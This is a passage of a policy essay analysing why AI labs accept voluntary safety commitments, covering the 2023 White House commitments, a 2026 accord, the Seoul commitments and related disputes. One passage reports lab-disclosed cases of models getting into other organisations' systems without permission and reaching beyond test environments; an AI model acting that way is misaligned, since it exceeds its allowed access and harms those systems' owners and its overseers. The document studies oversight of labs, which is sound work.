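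Berkowitz offered this explanation for September 2026, writing that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". But by then legislators were already asking to stay in session to act on AI. The model implies that preventing a law stops being worthwhile when the public can organise easily. A lab might then do better to influence the law's content.

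### Capture, and who should police the industry

David Sacks raised the possibility that the labs' talk of pacing was "another bid for regulatory capture". A company seeking regulatory capture wants a law that burdens its competitors more than itself, rather than no law at all. Anthropic, for example, would lose little if the government made every lab run tests that Anthropic already runs, while a smaller rival would have to build a testing team.

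Amodei's later proposals fit this charge only in part. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal AI law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm. A company trying to forestall regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, and one seeking favourable rules would not normally invite fifty states to add to them. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, because it could benefit from whatever the federal law required of its rivals.

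Karpf thinks Amodei has consistently asked only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, a view similar to Sacks's. But Karpf grants that Amodei's fears are genuine, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that the industry should not police itself, even if its leaders mean well, because they will revise their proposals when these get in the way of business.

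Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth as much for the same work, they will eventually apply to join the company they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. He would rather see the government enforce rules, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable.

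Showing that a lab is sincere would answer Sacks but not Karpf. Answering Karpf would require showing that a voluntary check held even when the lab badly wanted to remove it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's defenders say that the company makes sacrifices because its leaders believe in them. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, and insists that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety techniques. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

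In his most detailed example, recruiting, new hires tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it.

This mechanism has much in common with the leverage view. Anthropic may adopt a practice out of conviction, but its competitors follow because they are losing recruits. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* gives a similar example from the food industry. The animal-rights group PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 and launched a public campaign because it thought McDonald's was lagging behind Burger King and Wendy's. Once one company has made a change, the others find it harder to say that the change is impossible.

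When a practice helps a lab recruit, it is difficult to tell whether the lab acts from conviction or self-interest, because attracting recruits is good for business. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large companies as customers. A long delay to a new model is a better test of conviction, since the lab can't sell the model in the meantime.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tries to lead on capability in order to lead on safety, which pushes other labs to speed up as well as to become more careful. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can pull others upward to some extent without being in front. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration. He also has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story, which is that candidates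 who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about and so give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

The upward pull seems weak. Several labs have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that say which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. After grading such policies, Johnston wrote that they differed mostly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks. Campaigners can also weaken the pull. Johnston criticised advertisements that attacked labs for admitting how dangerous AI might be, because they encouraged companies to keep quiet. Animal welfare groups, by contrast, publicly praise a company that moves first, partly as a signal to its competitors.

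### Where the views part

The views give different answers on four points. The table separates the two explanations in which labs act for their own reasons.

| | Only what rivals cannot exploit | Leverage | Forestalling law | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do joint promises change conduct? | Yes, if all rivals are bound and cheating would show | Yes, while somebody can punish a breach | A little, while a law is likely | Mostly in labs that meant to act anyway |
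| Can leverage take something of competitive value? | Hardly ever | Yes, above all with a legal veto | Rarely; the lab offers a cheaper substitute | Perhaps, but the lab also makes such sacrifices unasked |
| Will a lab slow frontier work alone? | Only if its lead is safe | Yes, to avoid a larger loss | Briefly and in public, when a law is near | Yes, when it thinks the danger is serious |
| Do concessions last if rivals do not match them? | Only the ones rivals cannot exploit | As long as the pressure lasts | Until the threat of a law passes | Yes, and rivals start to copy them |

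Both views are compatible with joint promises having some effect, so finding that labs did something after signing does little to distinguish them. Comparing promises within the same set is more informative. If labs all signed the same promises but keep the easy ones and neglect the demanding ones, then a shared promise isn't enough by itself, and we should ask whether anybody was checking or could impose a penalty.

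The leverage view can be tested against the view that labs protect their competitive position above everything else. A good test is a case where a lab wanted something valuable, such as easier access to capital, and an outsider could block it. If the lab gave up a large part of what it wanted while its competitors gave up nothing, leverage can win costly concessions. If it kept the valuable part and gave up something symbolic, the competitive view and the forestalling view both become more plausible.

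A unilateral slowdown is harder to interpret. One that is shorter than the lab's lead fits all four columns, particularly if legislators are restless and staff have just signed a petition. A slowdown would favour conviction only if it were long enough to put first place at risk and came when nobody could punish the lab for carrying on, and it would favour leverage only if it followed a specific threat.

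On the last point, the evidence is what happened just before a concession lapsed. If a lab drops a safeguard after a rival launches a product without one, competition is the likely reason. If the lab drops it after a bill fails or protests end, the safeguard probably depended on pressure. Amodei's theory makes the stronger prediction that other labs will adopt the safeguard before the first lab drops it.

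## Do joint promises change conduct? The White House commitments of 2023

The first joint promises from frontier labs followed a spring of public alarm about AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and the open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared about a week later. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology's dangers. By the end of the month, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

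By then the White House had called the companies in. Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May. On 21 July President Biden announced voluntary commitments from those four companies, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

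The White House could not punish a company that declined to sign. But Congress was discussing AI laws, and Biden could issue executive orders without it. In October 2023 he signed one that made some safety reporting compulsory for developers of the largest models. The companies had said their promises would last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so they knew when they signed that some rules might follow.

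### Eight promises, several of them familiar

Several of the eight commitments described things the leading labs already did. OpenAI, for instance, had published results of outside experts' tests of GPT-4 in March 2023 and begun paying outsiders who reported security flaws in April. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement about the leading labs, and some of the later signatories had far fewer of these practices in place when they signed.

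| Commitment | What the companies promised | New in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To attack their own models before release, with outside help, looking for dangers such as assistance with weapons or hacking | Mostly existing practice, though the list of dangers was longer |
| Information sharing | To tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Largely new |
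| Weight security | To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff | An existing aim, with some new procedures |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find flaws in AI systems | Partly new |
| Watermarking | To mark AI-made sound and pictures so that people can recognise them | Largely new |
| Public reporting | To publish each model's abilities, limits and risks | Mostly existing practice |
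| Research on social risks | To study bias, protect privacy and children, and support safety teams | Mostly existing practice |
| Society's great challenges | To apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and to educate the public | Mostly existing practice |

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, this bound a lab that pulled ahead of its rivals but exempted one that stayed just behind the leader. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which removed that exemption.

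### Thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues checked how far the 16 companies had kept the commitments. They divided the text into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken directly from it. For every company and indicator, two of the researchers separately searched for evidence in what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, and gave a score of 1 or 0. The pair agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

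One indicator came from a promise to empower "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed, on evidence that included safety assessments before launch and permission to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored 0, which lowered OpenAI's total score by 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's team may have had the authority to act on risks, but Wang and colleagues found no document showing this.

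OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. The average was 52%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic and Microsoft also appear in the company list at 83%, with Google at 80% and Meta and Amazon at 67%. (These individual scores don't quite match the group averages in the same paper, but the discrepancy is less than three points.)

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since the later group still had 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems right, because later signers such as Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software to organisations, and a promise to report on the dangers of a frontier model means little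 to a company that doesn't train one. The gap therefore reflects which companies signed first more than the effect of signing.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review reached broadly similar conclusions. The magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

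### What a score can miss

The scoring gives no credit for work that a company did not disclose, although only the public-reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A lab that had excellent security but never discussed it would score 0 for security. Wang and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that companies that make public promises should show how they are keeping them, and that most could reveal more without harming themselves.

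Nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed, which is a more serious problem for anyone studying concessions. One of the standard searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so a practice could earn a point even if it was older than the promise. A lab that met 23 indicators before it signed and 25 afterwards would score 83%, the same as OpenAI, despite adding only two practices. The study therefore can't show how much the promises changed conduct, only how closely conduct matched them at the end of 2024.

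High scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents some abuse from being detected. OpenAI earned the point for testing against every danger on the White House's list, but the Washington Post reported that it had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in a single week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes an OpenAI whistleblower saying of that episode, "We basically failed at the process."

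The commitments may have helped bring about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month that they promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, which suggests that the White House at least hurried them along. But a forum is a small burden on its members, and all four joined together, so none lost ground to the others.

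### Neglected promises

If labs protect their competitive position above everything else, we would expect them to have neglected the promises that would help a rival. If they were only being discreet, the low scores would instead be on subjects that are awkward to discuss in public. The table compares six of the promises, and its last two columns are again a matter of judgement.

| Promise | Companies' average score | Would keeping it help rivals? | Awkward to disclose? |
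|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | No, it attracts customers | No |
| Share information with other companies | 44% | Somewhat | Partly |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Hardly | No |
| Secure model weights | 17% | Only if it slows research | Yes |
| Share information with governments | 13% | Hardly | Partly |
| Test for every listed danger | 13% | Yes, if it delays a launch | Partly |

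Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Competition is a poor explanation for these low scores. Strict security can slow researchers down, but it also protects a lab's lead, since anyone who steals a model's weights has the model.

Discretion explains more, because describing defences can help attackers. Even so, each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Those three companies scored 67% on security. Many of the zeros belong to companies with few valuable weights to steal, and Meta and Stability AI were giving away the weights of their main models. The 17% average is therefore a poor guide to security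 at the labs that most needed it.

The low score for rewarding outsiders who find faults is harder to excuse. Companies call these rewards bug bounties, and they work only if outsiders know about them, so secrecy can't explain why eight companies scored zero. A bounty would also reveal little to competitors. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed labs' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer in 2024 that the commitment's wording was so vague that a bounty could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Paying outsiders to find embarrassing faults is a nuisance for companies, and nobody was checking whether they kept the promise.

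Seven companies earned the point for sharing information with each other, but only two earned the one for sharing it with the government. If companies were holding back for fear of rivals, one would expect the opposite, although companies that share with each other also get something in return. The two that earned the point for government sharing, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues didn't count membership of a large government-run consortium, because they saw no evidence that companies gave it non-public information.

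Competition looks most plausible as an explanation for the gaps in testing, because a thorough test takes time and a rival could launch first. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger listed in the commitments. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta told Transformer that it tested instead for autonomous hacking, which could be an early step towards self-copying. But OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other at least as hard as anyone else, so competition cannot fully explain why the others fell short.

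Watermarking's average score of 92% is inflated because companies without audio or image models got the points automatically. The seven companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. They could follow an industry standard for labelling content, so each had a clear task and knew that others were doing the same. This fits the view that joint action makes promises easier to keep, but watermarking is also a smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

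The pattern suggests that companies kept promises that suited their business or required something specific, and neglected vague ones when nobody was checking. Competition may have led labs to shorten some tests. But keeping most of the neglected promises would have given rivals little advantage, so the record is not strong evidence that labs refuse only concessions that rivals could exploit.

### After the change of president

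When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", led to an AI Action Plan that July. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan as focusing on deregulation and American dominance in AI. The 2023 commitments did not depend on Biden's order, and under their terms they would continue until regulation replaced them. But they had no monitoring system, and the new administration had little reason to remind companies of promises made to its predecessor.

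The companies did not disown the commitments. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed "White House voluntary commitments", presumably those of 2023, among the safety measures frontier developers had already adopted. By then the commitments served OpenAI as evidence of good conduct in an argument about what the federal government should do next.

The government was also becoming more interested in frontier models. In early August 2026 it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to clear up confusion about how it would regulate them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Eight weeks later it produced a much more public agreement.

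### The accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered the federal government to adopt the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

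Its text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stopping models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
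- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord's wording about hacking clearly came from incidents the labs had disclosed. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Some of the labs' leaders had also been asking for slower development. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so on that point the White House asked for less than some of the companies had offered.

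Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though the signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", Basu reported. In the November essay, Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised on its own. The demand for an outside evaluator therefore added little to Anthropic's commitments, but it added more for any company that had made no such promise.

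Compared with the commitments of 2023, the accord is narrower and pays more attention to checking.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, eventually 16 | Six companies |
| Main demand | Specific safety, security and openness measures | A system of controls and audits |
| When it applies | Mainly before a new model's release | During training and use |
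| Outside checks | Outside testers examine models | An outside auditor examines the company's controls |
| Public reporting | Companies report on models' abilities and risks | No duty to publish audits in the reported terms |
| Deadlines | None for most promises | None at first; dates agreed in December |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, and includes Musk's company, which did not. A joint duty to hire auditors should do little to disadvantage any of the six signatories against the others, so labs ought to accept it if they mainly fear falling behind each other. They ought to accept it too if they mainly fear a law, since the accord let Trump respond to a run of alarming incidents without new regulation.

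Its first weeks produced a task force but few visible results. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to set up its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for being late (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

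The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That order is slightly odd, because the companies will have to choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

Auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors and called the gap a giant loophole. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argued that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both would gain from rules that favoured established firms like theirs. But their worry resembles Karpf's about embedded evaluators: a company that picks and pays its own examiner can look for a lenient one.

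Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a progress report after six months. The accord suits its signatories better than its predecessor did, since most of them train frontier models. It is still vague about what counts as a "robust" control. An outside auditor could discover much more than researchers reading company websites, but unless somebody publishes the findings, the public may learn only that each company has hired an auditor.

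## Do joint promises bind where it is costly? The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies that signed agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model that proved too dangerous. The White House commitments of July 2023 had not obliged any company to hold back a model.

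Sixteen companies signed at first, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai (China). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, lists four companies that joined later: Magic and Nvidia, both American, and the Chinese start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, never signed.

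### A promise to stop

Each company had to publish its framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and describe those safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Companies could revise their frameworks if they gave their reasons in public. They also reaffirmed a list of good practices, most of which repeated the White House commitments.

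"In the extreme", the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This was the costly part of the commitments, because a lab might discover the danger only after paying for most of the training. It would then have an expensive model it could not sell, while its rivals carried on.

The lab also could not know how long it would have to wait. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Keeping that risk low is difficult partly because developers have to prevent jailbreaks. A lab that couldn't prevent them might have to withhold the model until somebody found a better defence.

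Signing together gives a lab only limited protection against losing ground to competitors, because labs reach dangerous capabilities at different times. Suppose Lab A reaches a dangerous level in January and Lab B would reach it in May, and each would need six months to build adequate safeguards. If both stop at that level, A resumes in July and B in November, so A keeps its four-month lead. But if B has set a higher threshold, it continues past that level in May and is two months ahead when A resumes. Pausing leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged only if they share a threshold, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own.

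Each company also decides whether it has crossed its threshold. It tests its own models and may continue if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments mention involving outside evaluators and home governments, but mostly only "as appropriate", and they include no outside body to judge compliance and no penalty for breaking them. Britain's science department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, given that labs had been slow to provide the access promised at Bletchley.

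### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Some companies had a framework before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to the version history in METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Nine more companies had published frameworks by March 2025. The table shows the position in late 2025, based mainly on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

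| Outcome | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Published after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

xAI met the deadline only with a draft, and took until August 2025 to finish it. Mistral, the leading AI company in the country that hosted the Paris summit, still had no framework in mid-2026. None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published one either. The record on Zhipu is inconsistent, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed its framework as published that November. By July 2026 the institute had concluded that the company had none.

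The Midas Project (2025), Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Apart from bad grades like these, companies faced few consequences for missing the deadline.

Publishing a framework was not a concession by Anthropic or OpenAI, which had both done so months before the summit. Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because it may have hurried to publish before the summit. For the companies that followed, it probably was a concession, though a small one. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea in the eight months between Anthropic's first policy and the summit, but nine more companies did in the ten months after it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" could explain some of that increase,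 since the leading labs had shown that such a document was possible, but its suddenness suggests that the governments' deadline mattered more. Some companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act.

These companies gave up some staff time and freedom of action, but hardly any competitive advantage. Even so, eight of the 17 signatories that had no framework before the summit failed to produce a full one. Most of the eight had less to write about because they were not at the frontier, but they had still made the commitment.

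### What the frameworks would make a lab do

METR found in December 2025 that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development. The Seoul commitments required both, but only six frameworks had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. These counts include some weak conditions.

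In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how firm the 12 frameworks were. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

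No company scored above 50% on halting development or deployment. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could arguably continue if a rival's model could already do the same damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had built a model with the same dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own model. This is good evidence that labs were reluctant to promise a costly halt while rivals were free to continue. But the labs may not have been thinking only of their market position. Anthropic argued that in such a case its own model would add little to the danger, which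 would give even a lab with no interest in profit a reason to continue. Under either explanation, the promise is weakest when a rival is reckless. Several labs loosened their promises further in 2026.

Most of the thresholds would also be hard for an outsider to check. The signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Many used terms such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without saying how much help would count. OpenAI came closer by defining its threshold for AI that improves itself as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which somebody with access to its records could at least try to measure.

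The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a detailed scoring scheme. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but it leaves the grading to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers, gathered up to 3 June 2026.

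| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The median score among all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The standard was deliberately much higher than the Seoul promise, so the percentages do not measure how much of that promise each company kept. Like the scores for the White House commitments, they are based only on what companies published. Anthropic's score predates a major revision of its policy in February 2026, but the panel's grade reflects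 that revision.

Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it made more explicit commitments. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in 2025 that Google did some good safety research but promised little in its policies.

Neither assessment found much to stop a lab's leaders from overruling their own safety staff. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release if executives objected. A committee of OpenAI's board can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is a real check, but the board is also responsible for the company's success.

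Competition doesn't explain all of these gaps. Appointing an executive to take charge of risk would give rivals almost no advantage, yet only Anthropic had documented such a position. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing promise on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. So most companies left out things that at least one other company had already promised. Some of the best promises came from companies behind the frontier, which may have made them easily because they didn't expect to have to keep them. But the leading labs didn't copy each other's best ideas very thoroughly either, which is some evidence against the theory that good practices spread by example.

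### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 campaigners tried to hold Google to a much less demanding part of the Seoul commitments, which requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess its models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about its safety testing.

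A chronology of what followed appears in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, the usual safety report, because the release was "experimental". On 9 April Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised the White House such reports. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part.

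Google published a model card on 16 April, when it moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", 22 days after the release. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It issued more technical reports by June, but still didn't identify the testers or say whether any government was involved.

PauseAI supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer, and volunteers emailed their members of parliament. On 29 August PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". The press reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI's page now lists 63. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and two bishops. Only 14 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of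 Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- say which government agencies and outside testers examined each model, and when.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google did tell TIME, which had the letter before publication, that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after releasing it. This was one of the facts that campaigners had been asking for.

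Whether Google broke its promise depends on which commitment is at issue. The commitments call for companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" but don't require them to let a government test a model before release. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of that clause. The complaint about explaining outsiders' involvement is stronger, because Google had refused for months to answer a simple question, but the commitments set no deadline for the explanation. They also don't define deployment, so Google could argue that an "experimental" model was exempt while the public was using it.

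Answering the question would have taken Google almost no effort and given OpenAI or Anthropic no useful advantage. Committing to a fixed timetable for reports would have been a little harder, since it might have delayed a launch by a few weeks. If labs concede whatever their rivals cannot exploit, we would expect Google at least to have named its testers. The weakness of the pressure helps explain its reluctance. The signatories had no power over Google's products, the British government didn't join them, and few customers choose a model by its safety report. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI also fell short, releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card although it had promised in its own framework to share test results.

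Google's practice did improve. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that it had given the AI Security Institute early access and named several outside firms that had assessed the model. This mostly met the third demand. The letter may have helped, but Google had a stronger reason to document its testing because the EU's rules for general-purpose models had started to apply that August.

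## A reversal within days: OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, during a scandal over its treatment of departing employees. Four days earlier, the journalist Kelsey Piper had revealed that employees who left could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they refused to sign a lifelong ban on criticising the company. OpenAI dropped the ban within a week. By contrast, Google took months a year later to say anything about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

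### What leavers had to sign

Start-ups often pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company, which employees earn gradually. On a typical four-year schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half of the grant. That half has "vested", and most people regard it as pay they have already earned. OpenAI's employees often expected to get most of their pay this way, according to Vox, which published Piper's reports.

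A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise somebody. Companies commonly buy this promise from departing employees with extra money, such as a few weeks' salary. OpenAI offered its departing employees only the equity they already had. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that former employees could not admit it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, left without signing and believed he had given up a huge sum.

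People who signed also became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement, according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after Piper's first report. More than 500 people might have signed, according to the post. Some of them had gone on to jobs in AI policy or in testing models for safety, where others could mistake their silence about OpenAI for approval.

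### Six days in May

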